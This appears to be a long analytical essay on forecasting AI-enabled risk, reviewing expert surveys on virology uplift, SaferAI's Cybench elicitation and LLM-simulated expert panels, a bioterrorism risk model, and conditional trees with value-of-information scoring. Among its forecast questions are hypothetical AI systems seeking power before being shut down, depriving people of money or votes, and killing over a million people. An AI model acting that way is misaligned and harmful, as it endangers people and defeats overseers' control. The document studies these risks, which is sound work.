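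A model can beat every virologist on the test and still get nearly half of the questions wrong. The marking is strict, so some of those wrong answers will be nearly right. But an expert might notice bad advice, while someone with no training would struggle to tell it from good advice. This is one reason why a model that outscores the experts could help a novice less than one might expect.

Models that a company does not control now also achieve high scores. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) places the company's open-weight model Beam among the highest scorers on the text-only questions, where experts average 21.1%. The company adds that the test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

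### What the experts expected from safeguards

For the questions about safeguards, the institute replaced the written test with the more direct assumption that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus.

The experts then assumed that two kinds of safeguard were in place. First, developers had to keep the most advanced models proprietary, so that nobody could download them, and guard against jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request so that a model answers something it should refuse. The second safeguard applied to companies that make DNA and similar molecules from genetic sequences sent by customers. In 2025, TIME noted, no law obliged these companies to check what they were making, but in the scenario major economies required them to screen both the customers and the orders.

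In the 50% version, the two safeguards together removed about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline. They also brought the estimate back close to the baseline in the 10% version. TIME quoted Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, as saying there are good policy responses to the risk.

This drop is encouraging, but part of it may result from how the question was set up. Respondents assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a virus, and then assumed measures meant to stop AI from doing so. Some of the drop could therefore mean only that a capability adds little risk if attackers can't use it. Screening is different because it could stop someone who already has the skill. The combined figure does not show how much each safeguard contributed to the drop.

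The assumption that models would be proprietary has also become less realistic. Anyone can download a model like Beam, and the experts' 0.4% estimate didn't account for that, even if Beam is weaker than the best proprietary models. The relevant estimate would assume screening and jailbreak protections but no ban on open weights, and it would presumably be higher.

### Different conditions, similar answers

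The experts' answers differed surprisingly little between conditions. The median was 1.25% if half of all non-experts could synthesise influenza virus, and 1.5% if a model matched a team of virologists on a written test. The world would have changed enormously if the first condition were met, while the second is a much weaker assumption because it leaves open whether anyone can use the model's advice.

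This is mathematically possible because neither condition implies the other, and with 46 respondents, a difference of a quarter of a percentage point may well be noise. But it is puzzling that the influenza figure is not much higher.

Perhaps the experts think that skill stops being the main constraint fairly early. If very few people want to start an epidemic, the risk levels off once most of them have the skill, because giving it to millions of harmless people adds no risk. If the experts reasoned this way, their answers are sensible and give some information about how they think attacks happen.

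The respondents might also have treated every scenario as "AI has become very good at biology" and given roughly the same answer each time. Or they might have started from their own baseline and raised it by whatever felt like a serious amount. In either case, the 1.5% would mostly reflect how worried experts are about capable AI in general, and would have very little to do with the Virology Capabilities Test. Asking about a much easier virology test would help to tell these explanations apart. If experts still answered 1.5%, the particular test would have little effect on their forecasts.

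The survey gives decent evidence that experts see capabilities of this kind as dangerous, but much weaker evidence that they see a given capability as more dangerous than the next one on the list. This matters for anyone using the study to decide which test result should trigger stronger safeguards.

### Who answered

The institute recruited faculty from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at think tanks. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate. About a quarter had expertise only in biosecurity, and 17% only in laboratory work.

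*We don't know how concerned experts are*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the institute invited about 1,500 experts and 46 of them (3%) finished the survey. The invitation said to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. The post concludes that the results shouldn't change anyone's mind much.

A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who answer hold different views from those who don't, which is quite plausible here. A virologist who thinks AI-assisted bioterrorism is unrealistic has little reason to spend up to two working days on a survey about it. This bias could raise the conditional forecast more than the baseline, in which case taking the ratio of the two would not cancel it out.

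The post may be too dismissive. The institute did not choose the superforecasters for any interest in biology, yet they gave similar answers. When Parry and colleagues later surveyed 77 people about a slightly broader outcome, the median baseline was again 0.3%. That survey is only a partial check, because it came from the same institute and drew on the same kinds of people.

Donoughe co-authored the survey and also works for the organisation that built the test. Other people made the forecasts, but the survey's co-authors chose the scenarios and which one to follow up.

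### How much the medians hide

The institute's charts include a 95% confidence interval around each median. The interval shows how much the median might have differed if the institute had surveyed a different 46 people from the same pool, not the range of opinion. With 46 respondents, it runs roughly from the 17th-lowest answer to the 30th-lowest. About 70% of the respondents can fall outside it, so experts can disagree widely even when the interval is narrow.

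Forecasters disagree widely on questions like this one. The middle half of the baseline estimates that Parry and colleagues collected spans a factor of 200. A fivefold rise is small by comparison, and many people's conditional forecasts will be lower than other people's baselines.

People who disagree this much about the level of risk could still agree about how much the capability multiplies it. One expert might raise an estimate of the annual risk from 0.005% to 0.025%, and another from 1% to 5%. Both think the capability makes an epidemic five times as likely. If most experts agreed on that, it would be a real finding, but the medians can't show whether they do. Even then, the two experts should disagree about policy, because the first expects one extra epidemic in 5,000 years and the second expects four in a century.

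It is also unclear whether a policymaker should care most about the median. If there is a reasonable chance that the most worried experts are right, their estimates account for most of the expected deaths, but the median gives those estimates no extra weight for being far from the rest.

The size of the increase is contested. AI Frontiers argues that publicly available models with expert virology skills raise biological risk by orders of magnitude, because they offer hundreds of millions of people abilities that only a few hundred top virologists had before. The median expert in the study evidently did not fully accept this argument. Part of the gap between the two estimates may arise because the study's forecasts covered "human-caused" epidemics, which can include laboratory accidents. The argument also treats people with access to a model as if they had the skill, an assumption that Active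 Site's trial puts in doubt.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models attacks by individuals and very small groups and finds an increase from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, which is closer to the survey's. The model drew partly on forecasting data, so it is not an independent check.

A commenter on the forum post suggested asking virologists narrower questions, such as whether first-timers could carry out key laboratory techniques. Virologists have watched many beginners try these techniques, but they have no special knowledge of how many people want to start an epidemic.

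## Estimating one step of an attack from a test result

When an expert tells the Forecasting Research Institute that the annual risk of an epidemic would rise from 0.3% to 1.5%, those two numbers combine many judgments, including how well a chatbot teaches, how many people want to start an epidemic and how good the defences are. The alternative is to split the path to the harm into steps, estimate how a test result would change each step, and calculate the overall risk from those estimates.

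Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If a model that passed a certain test would raise the success rate to 3% and change nothing else, the damage would rise to $30 million. The expert only has to judge the success rate, and a professional who investigates attacks may have relevant experience.

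### The Cybench pilot

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, tried this on one step of a cyberattack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a crime group tricks its way into a large US company with targeted emails, installs malicious software, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. The researchers asked only how likely the group is to develop and deploy the software successfully, given that the emails have worked.

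The capability test was Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from security competitions. It measures each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers chose five puzzles with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked experts to assume that it was the hardest puzzle a model could solve, and to estimate the group's chance of success with that model's help. They told the experts to assume that the group had full access to the model's abilities, so the estimates don't account for whether safeguards would have stopped the group.

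The researchers also gave the experts a starting figure from professional forecasters in another study, a 25% chance of success without any model. SaferAI calls this the baseline, but unlike the baseline estimates discussed so far, it assumes that AI gives no help. Dividing an expert's answer by 25% therefore shows how much AI helps the attackers, not how much a new test result should change an estimate, since models may already be helping.

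Everything took place in a two-hour online workshop, with 15 minutes per puzzle to read, answer, discuss and revise. Of 20 experts invited, nine took part. Two left after the first hour, and the researchers excluded two others who had misread the question. That leaves seven people's answers for the two easiest puzzles and five for the rest. The experts worked in two discussion groups, and their published answers give these averages:

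| Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

At the time, a leading model such as OpenAI's o1 could reliably solve most of the puzzles that had taken people up to about half an hour. The researchers concluded from a curve fitted to the answers that such models raised the group's chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. They put the chance at 40% to 65% with a model that saturates Cybench, meaning it can solve essentially all of the puzzles.

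The second range makes the experts look more united than they were. For the hardest puzzle, two experts answered 38% and the other three answered 70%, 70% and 75%, so nobody's answer was between 40% and 65%. Like the intervals in the biology survey, the range seems to describe uncertainty about an average rather than the spread of opinion.

### Why the two groups disagreed

Both groups had the same materials, and the organisers had put people from the same institution into different groups. Group A reasoned that many crime groups have limited technical skill, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought the puzzles were isolated challenges, whereas real attacks are messy and involve many connected problems. It added that few people know how to use a model well for such work.

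This disagreement is about what the test means, and measuring more models on more puzzles of the same kind would not resolve it. Murray and colleagues call the distance between a test result and its real-world implications the inference gap. They suggest narrowing this gap with tests that resemble the harm more closely, such as controlled trials of uplift. But *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges that nobody can run a realistic trial with a state's best hackers, and that no trial can measure a model that doesn't exist yet.

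The discussions may have widened the split. After talking with the others, one member of group B decided to think more about whether a puzzle resembled a real network and less about how hard it was. This change could reflect learning or conformity, and because only two people were left in the group, their close agreement is weak evidence for either.

Some of the variation arose because the question left details open. Participants wanted to know how strong the company's defences were, how skilled the criminals were at using language models, and how long they had. Some assumed that the model could solve the puzzle consistently, and others that it had done so once. One person lowered their answer for the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30% after the discussion. Experts also doubted that solving time was a good measure of difficulty, since some puzzles take a long time only because they are tedious.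 The average answer did not rise between the second and third puzzles, although the third took three times as long to solve.

The puzzles came in ascending order, and some participants said they felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. This can't explain the gap between the groups, since both saw the same order. But group B's average rose by only 11 percentage points over the whole series, and that inclination could account for much of the rise. Researchers could easily test this by showing the puzzles in random order or showing each expert only one.

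### A stricter question and a whole attack

Murray and colleagues' December 2025 methodology removed several of these ambiguities. A model now counts as able to solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten. It must also be able to solve the easier tasks, and it mostly fails on harder ones. The researchers encourage experts to consider what else such a model could probably do, rather than focus on the skill in that one task. This is the generalisation that group B distrusted, though each expert still decides how far to take it. The condition is also idealised, because real models do not pass and fail tasks in strict order of difficulty.

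Experts now give ranges as well as best guesses, and they have weeks instead of minutes to do so. Between the two rounds of estimates, superforecasters question them about weak points in their reasoning. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and participants don't have to agree.

The researchers tested one of the specialists who review their figures for attacks without AI. They falsified three of twelve probabilities and the rationales for them, and the specialist objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and spotting a wrong figure about familiar attacks is easier than judging the effect of a future model.

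The companion cyber report applies the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, the researchers estimate the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They combine these estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which, and repeatedly draw random values from the experts' ranges to get a spread of possible annual damage.

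Human experts supplied the estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. This scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, according to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's post about the project.

The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, and this disagreement grew as the assumed model became more capable. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Some answers were also odd. One expert gave an estimate one third of the figure for attacks without AI, apparently because they overlooked that figure, and another gave the same estimate at every level of capability.

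The experts' estimates rose more steeply with scores on BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws, than with scores on Cybench. This may be because experts find realistic tasks more informative, or just because the chosen BountyBench tasks span a wider range of difficulty.

### Language models as simulated experts

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI replaced the experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave it descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists to play. In each role, the model analysed the benchmark task, estimated its effect on a step of the attack, checked its answer for over- or underconfidence, and then gave a final figure. A human expert reviewed the results for implausible values.

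SaferAI tested whether such simulated experts could judge the difficulty of Cybench tasks from their descriptions, whether their risk estimates rose with difficulty, and whether they responded sensibly to stronger attackers or defenders. They did reasonably well on all three. On the ransomware scenario, their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. The human experts therefore expected a much larger total increase in damage from AI, in some cases more than ten times as large.

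The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task, which makes little sense if a model that solves the harder task can also solve the easier one. The human experts' estimates were more consistent, but the researchers acknowledge that these experts saw all the tasks together, so the consistency doesn't clearly make their estimates a better reflection of expert judgment.

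Late-2025 AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' stated reason for the reductions was that current AI tools can mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. The researchers also found a statistical cause. Suppose that, without AI, an attack has a 95% chance of costing $1 million and a 5% chance of costing $41 million, for an average of $3 million. If a simulated expert estimates $1 million with a narrow range for attacks with AI, the average falls by two-thirds, even though nobody has claimed that AI makes attacks less harmful. Something similar happened in both scenarios, which illustrates why SaferAI advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

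In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), Lorenz and Fritz, who also co-authored the cyber report, reran both SaferAI studies with other models. On the original pilot, GPT-5.1's answers differed from group A's by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by almost 17. Claude Opus 4.1 gave even higher estimates than group A, but SaferAI's own simulated experts had resembled the more cautious humans. A simulated panel's answer depends on which model simulates the experts, so it can't settle the dispute between the groups.

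Five simulated specialists that run on one model are closer to one opinion than to five, because changing the role adds less variety than changing the model. In the ransomware study, estimates from different roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task in the first round, and by only 0.5 after the simulated discussion. Estimates from different models playing the same role still differed by 4.4 points after the discussion.

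The best evidence in favour of simulated experts comes from questions with known answers. Lorenz and Fritz hid the benchmark score of one AI system at a time and asked the models to predict it from the others. The two leading models were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean of the other systems. But predicting one benchmark score from others does not test the inference from a score to a crime, which is where the human experts disagreed.

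However, simulated panels are easy to rerun. In the ransomware study, most of the simulated experts started from the wrong figure for ransom payments because the briefing was ambiguous. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the written reasoning, clarified the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1's answers then came within 6% of the human median. Making the same correction with human experts would have meant reconvening the panel.

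### Cybench since the pilot

Models have since improved from solving around a fifth of Cybench in early 2025 to more than half by that autumn. AI World reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced in April 2026, scored 100% on the first attempt, though Anthropic uses only 35 of the 40 tasks. AI World adds that Anthropic had already declared Cybench no longer useful for tracking progress.

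The pilot's most extreme condition was therefore met about a year after the pilot appeared. Taken at face value, the experts' answers imply that criminals with unrestricted access to such a model would succeed at this step about half the time or more, compared with a quarter of the time without AI. Nobody has measured whether they do. The estimates also don't cover stronger models. SaferAI's own rules call for benchmarks on which the best models score well below the maximum, and Cybench stopped meeting that standard within months of the December 2025 papers.

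Newer tests come closer to what group B wanted. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a later version of Mythos completed every simulated attack set by the UK's AI Security Institute. This moves the evidence towards group A, because carrying out a whole simulated attack takes more than solving separate puzzles. AI World also mentions reports that Mythos found thousands of serious flaws in real software without human help.

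But the dispute continues at this higher level. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who think Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Some point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. SaferAI is now adding simulated attacks, records of AI models at work and reports of real incidents to its risk models, which should make them less dependent on two benchmarks.

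### From a laboratory trial to an annual probability

Cyber experts can consult decades of records of software flaws and breaches, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that no comparable database of biological attacks exists.

Righetti nevertheless built a step-by-step model of one biological scenario, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. The model leaves out states and other weapons such as anthrax. Righetti assumes no new safeguards and two hypothetical test results. In a randomised trial, AI enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to make a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel of experts judges that AI helps to produce satisfactory plans for an attack.

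The calculation starts with the number of people at each level of training and narrows this to those who could make a virus without being caught or stopped. It then applies the share who would try in a given year and the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic. With the two test results, the number of people capable of an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000, the annual probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

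The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that people with a doctorate in laboratory biology are several times as likely to attempt an attack as anyone else, and most of the newly capable people don't have one. A critic can dispute this assumption directly because the estimate states it, whereas a single forecast of the final risk would not reveal it.

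The trial result sets only one of the model's inputs, the share of science graduates who could make the virus, which rises from about 1% to 11%. Righetti assumed that the same AI would double the share among laboratory biologists, to 40%, and raise it tenfold among people with less training, to 1%. The model also doubles the rate at which people without a laboratory doctorate attempt attacks, which no laboratory trial could measure. The chance of being stopped and the one-in-five chance that an attack becomes an epidemic stay the same.

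Righetti's 90% ranges are wide: 0.02% to 1.4% a year without the test results and 0.15% to 13% with them. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. They had seen Righetti's figures, so the similarity is less reassuring than it would be if they had worked independently. The condition, an improvement of 10 percentage points, is also demanding, and Active Site's trial found nothing close to it.

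### Steps or the final harm

In the comments under *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a reader named Fabien argued that SaferAI would get better estimates by describing a model to experts in detail and asking them directly for the annual damage. Attacks may multiply once they become profitable, and companies may spend far more on defence once they start losing money. Experts can account for both effects when they estimate the total, but a calculation that treats the number of attacks and their success rate as independent leaves them out. Fabien also thought it suspicious that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. If they agree about every step but not the total, they must disagree with how the organisers combined the steps, and that disagreement doesn't show in the calculated result.

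SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about. Experts asked for an overall estimate may each imagine a different attack, and the organisers can't tell whether the experts disagree about the facts or have answered different questions. The group also cited older research in which splitting a question into parts improved estimates, but conceded that this may not apply to its own models.

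Both sides have a point, but I think compounding errors are a bigger danger than this exchange suggests. For the hardest Cybench puzzle, group A's average estimate was 1.9 times group B's. If the groups disagreed by that much on each of four steps, their estimates for the whole attack would differ by a factor of about 13. Unrelated errors would partly cancel out, but this kind would not, because a person who thinks puzzles are weak evidence about real attacks will give low estimates at every step.

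SaferAI's calculation leaves out how attackers and defenders might adapt. It assumes that an attack fails if any step fails, which understates the risk if attackers can work around a failed step. It also assumes that defences stay the same, which overstates the risk if defenders use AI too. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Estimating the risk directly avoids these two mistakes, but it requires forecasters to account for everything in one number, often a very small one, and readers can't tell where an error lies.

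Splitting an attack into steps is most clearly useful for finding where the danger lies. SaferAI points to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors whose probabilities were heavily criticised, and which the US regulator partly rejected in 1979. But the study also found that seemingly minor failures contributed more to the risk than the dramatic ones regulators worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident later that decade began with such minor failures. The precedent is imperfect because criminals, unlike reactor parts, adapt. Still, a company deciding what to defend needs to know which step AI makes easier, and it can't learn that from a forecast of total damage.

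The obvious experiment is to ask the same experts to estimate both the individual steps and the overall risk. If an expert's estimates for the steps imply an annual risk of 0.2% but their direct estimate is 1.5%, they can look for a step that seems wrong or a route that the calculation left out. Righetti's reviewers gave both individual inputs and overall judgments, which is a start. SaferAI says it would like to compare the two approaches but has lacked the time and the money to pay enough experts.

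## Conditional trees and how informative a test result would be

In the biology survey and the Cybench pilot, the researchers picked the test results and then asked experts about them. Neither study could show whether they had picked well. The choice matters because a forecaster has time for perhaps a dozen careful conditional forecasts, and there are hundreds of benchmarks, trials and incidents to ask about. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked experts which future events would change their minds about AI, then measured how much other forecasters expected to learn from each one. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and its first trial.

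### How a conditional tree is built

A conditional tree begins with today's estimate of an outcome's probability and branches at each event that would change that estimate. Each branch shows the probability that the event happens or doesn't. Each path ends with the probability of the outcome given everything on that path. In this study, the outcome was AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

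One tree from the study has two events. In the first, a panel of experts concludes by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens are possible and will soon be cheap to make. In the second, AI systems kill more than a million people by 2050 without anyone intending it, and the world's response does not noticeably reduce the risk of a repeat. The superforecasters' initial estimate was 0.94%. It would roughly halve if neither event happened and rise to 6.21% if both did. They gave a 2.82% chance that both would happen. The links in such a tree need not be causal.

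The first step in building the tree was a set of one-hour interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI or existential risk. Each interviewee gave a baseline estimate, then spent five to ten minutes listing events that could happen by 2030 and would raise it a lot. The interviewer read the list back, and the interviewee chose the best event or combination of events and gave a forecast conditional on it. Interviewees then did the same for 2050 and 2070, with each event building on the one before. Those who expected fast progress could choose earlier dates.

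Interviewees could only choose events they thought were at least 10% likely, given the earlier events on the path. Without this rule, they could have named something that was nearly the catastrophe itself. Even with it, they tended to choose dramatic, improbable events. The interviewers forgot to ask how likely the chosen event was, and later regretted it.

Most of these ideas were too vague to resolve. One expert proposed the arrival of an advanced AI that plans and is strategically aware, as defined by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The question writers turned this into whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident that such an AI existed, with a panel of experts as a fallback. In other cases, they changed a numerical threshold to make the answer less predictable. The interviews produced 75 questions.

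Eight superforecasters then gave quick forecasts on all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. The researchers chose a shorter list using these forecasts and the guesses of colleagues who knew the experts' views. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts also took part in this stage, but each answered only three or six questions. The survey software asked people to revise answers that broke the rules of probability.

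These ratings cover one event at a time, but a tree also requires a forecast for every combination of events. Seven of the superforecasters gave these forecasts for the top four questions, which have 16 possible combinations. Their estimate would be 10.7 times their baseline if all four events happened and 0.3 times their baseline if none did. Ten events would have required 1,024 forecasts from each person, so trees have to stay small. The experts never did this exercise, so the published diagram of their views only shows three separate questions side by side.

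### Value of information

A risk ratio shows how much a forecaster's estimate would rise if an event happened, but not how likely that rise is. Value of information accounts for both. It is the expected size of the change in the forecaster's estimate from learning whether the event happened.

An example in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) shows why a simple average of the possible changes in a forecast can't measure how informative a result would be. A forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and the chance of some warning event at 20%. If the event happens, the forecaster's estimate of catastrophe rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.41%. The average change is zero, because a 20% chance of rising by 2.37 percentage points cancels out an 80% chance of falling by 0.59 points. The average is zero for any forecaster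 who obeys the law of total probability, so the measure has to count both rises and falls as positive.

The researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose forecasters receive a score equal to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. The divergence is how much a forecaster should expect to lose by sticking with the old estimate when the new one is right. It is zero if the two are equal and grows as they move apart. For a new estimate p and an old estimate q:

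D(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Value of information is the average divergence over the two possible answers, each weighted by its probability:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(H|C), P(H)) + P(not C) × D(P(H|not C), P(H))

In the illustration, the divergence is 0.0175 if the event happens and 0.0023 if it doesn't. The value of information is therefore 0.2 × 0.0175 + 0.8 × 0.0023, or about 0.0053. A third of this comes from the event not happening, which would change the estimate less but is four times as likely.

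The number 0.0053 means little by itself, so the researchers compare it with the best possible question, one whose answer would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The value of that question depends only on the baseline:

Maximum VOI = −P(H) × ln P(H) − P(not H) × ln P(not H)

For a baseline of 1%, the maximum is 0.0560. The warning event's value is 0.0053, or about 9.5% of that. Using a percentage also allows a fairer comparison between people with different baselines, because someone at 25% has about 70 times as much to learn, by this measure, as someone at 0.1%.

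Even a terrible event scores zero if it would not change the forecaster's estimate of catastrophic risk. In an example that the Forecasting Research Institute published with the study's data, a participant put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3% and the chance of a cyberattack that killed or injured at least a hundred people at 15%. The participant's 3% estimate would stay the same after such an attack, so the question about the attack had no value for forecasting catastrophe.

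An alarming result can also score low because it is unlikely. Suppose the forecaster with the 1% baseline considers another event that would raise the estimate to 30% but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Its risk ratio is 30, compared with 3.4 for the original event, but its value of information is only about 1.4% of the maximum. This is because cases where the second event happens make up only 0.03 percentage points (0.1% × 30%) of the forecaster's 1% total risk, while cases where the original event happens make up about two thirds of it.

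A question about a rare event can therefore score high if much of the risk comes from cases where the event happens. One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance to AI systems depriving large numbers of people of things like money or votes by 2030, but would have raised their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if that happened. Those cases made up half of the forecaster's total extinction risk, and the question scored 25% of the maximum.

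The same arithmetic applies to capability tests. Treat the biology survey's medians, a baseline of 0.3% and a conditional forecast of 1.5%, as one person's views. If that person sees a 1% chance that a model matches the top team of virologists by the stated date, the expected information from finding out whether it does is about 0.6% of the maximum. If they see a 15% chance, it is about 13%. By the respondents' own expectations, asking about this result, which o3 soon achieved, would have been barely informative.

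Value of information is useful for choosing which questions to ask, but it depends on what people already expect, which may be wrong. Once a result is in, the relevant number is the forecast conditional on that result, however improbable the result seemed beforehand.

### Whether the interviews produced better questions

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from their interviews with ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. The popular questions covered topics such as AI-made films, chess and robot football. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters, at about 1.2% of the maximum compared with a little over 0.1%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Among questions that resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but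 the difference was not significant.

The ninefold figure depends a lot on the superforecaster who gave the 25% answer. The question about AI depriving people of money or votes averaged 3.55%, the highest of any question for 2030, but the other seven people's answers averaged about 0.5%. Replacing 3.55% with their average lowers the overall advantage to around six times, which is still large, so the result doesn't depend entirely on one person.

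A bigger problem is that the researchers selected the two sets differently. Most of the 13 interview questions had already done well in the first round of ratings, while the researchers chose the platform questions because many people had forecast on them. They also included two interview questions picked at random from those that had done badly in the first round, and these scored 0.02% and 0.26%, about the same as the platform questions. Two questions are weak evidence, but they suggest that a good part of the advantage came from screening for informativeness rather than from interviewing experts. A platform could screen its existing questions in the same way for far less money.

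The interviews covered a different mix of subjects from the platforms. Harm from AI made up 20% of the topics in the interview set and 7% of those on the platforms. Alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, made up 20% of the interview topics and 12% of the platform topics.

The small sample limits what we can learn from the individual ratings. Only four to six experts rated each question, and after correction for multiple comparisons, no two questions had significantly different ratings in either group. The participants were also unusual. The superforecasters all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%, with an average of 0.25%, and had recently spent weeks debating it. The experts, whom the institute found partly through its funder, averaged 16.8%. Since none of the superforecasters and almost all of the experts were worried, we can't tell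 whether the two groups rated questions differently because of their profession or their level of concern.

The first filter worked poorly for the experts too. Colleagues had guessed which questions the experts would find informative, and for the 2030 questions their guesses correlated negatively with the experts' ratings. Some of the 62 questions left out of the final comparison might have been more informative than those included.

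### Harms and capability milestones

The table shows how ten of the events scored, as average percentages of the maximum value of information.

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response does not reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI deprives many people of money, votes, movement or similar | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
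| Developers shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts expect cheap extinction-level pathogens soon | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Heavy AI spending, hard alignment problems and little political attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and apparently aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI does top executives' jobs, or research productivity exceeds its 1930 level | 2050 | 0.26% | 1.12% |
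| AI reaches parity with human intelligence | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| AI makes purchases on its own on a large scale | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |

For superforecasters, the top two events are actual harms, and the capability milestones are near the bottom. They gave human-level AI a 53% chance by 2040, but their average risk ratio for it was 1.0. An event that probable can't have a very high ratio, but the ratio would have been about 1.9 if they had thought that extinction required human-level AI by 2040. They evidently see a very capable AI as weak evidence about extinction until it starts doing damage. Revenue from deep learning is an exception, since it measures the growth of the industry, but its score varied a lot between respondents.

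Among the experts the pattern is weaker. AI depriving people of money or votes came first among the 2030 questions, but AI making purchases on its own, a capability milestone that the superforecasters considered almost uninformative, came second. Human-level AI scored more than three times as high as AI depriving people of money or votes. The experts' two highest scores went to questions about whether anyone had solved alignment or was taking it seriously. They also expected to learn much more from later events. Questions resolving between 2040 and 2070 averaged 5.9%, against 0.63% for those resolving by 2030, a significant difference (p = 0.043). This suggests that tests in the next few years are unlikely to settle the question of AI harm.

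McCaslin and colleagues suggest that governments that mainly track capabilities and investment may be overvaluing those signals, at least for forecasting extinction. Their figures support this more for the superforecasters than for the experts. A question about a million deaths is also bound to be informative about extinction, because such an event is much closer to extinction than a capability result is, but a government would want a warning before those deaths. Early warning is the main attraction of a capability test, and value of information doesn't account for it.

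Even the direction in which a harm should move the estimate is unclear. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary wondered why the experts' estimates would nearly double after AI had deprived people of money or votes, when such a shock might also push governments to act. The institute replied that very few experts had answered, and that they might not expect this particular harm to provoke a useful response. It added that a similar group, in its 2023 study, would become less worried if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. But that group had answered two versions of the question. In the longer exercise, its median estimate was 17% if the deaths happened and 23% if they didn't. In a ten-minute version, the figures were 37% and 23%. Either the wording or the extra time for thought reversed the effect.

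### Two camps look for a test they can agree on

Those answers come from the study behind *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The study was an adversarial collaboration, meaning that people who disagreed worked together to find out why. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant spent 31.

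The outcome being forecast was an existential catastrophe by 2100, which included extinction or a collapse that kept the human population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Several people in the worried group attributed their change to the attention AI risk had received from politicians and the public since the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything the skeptics had told them.

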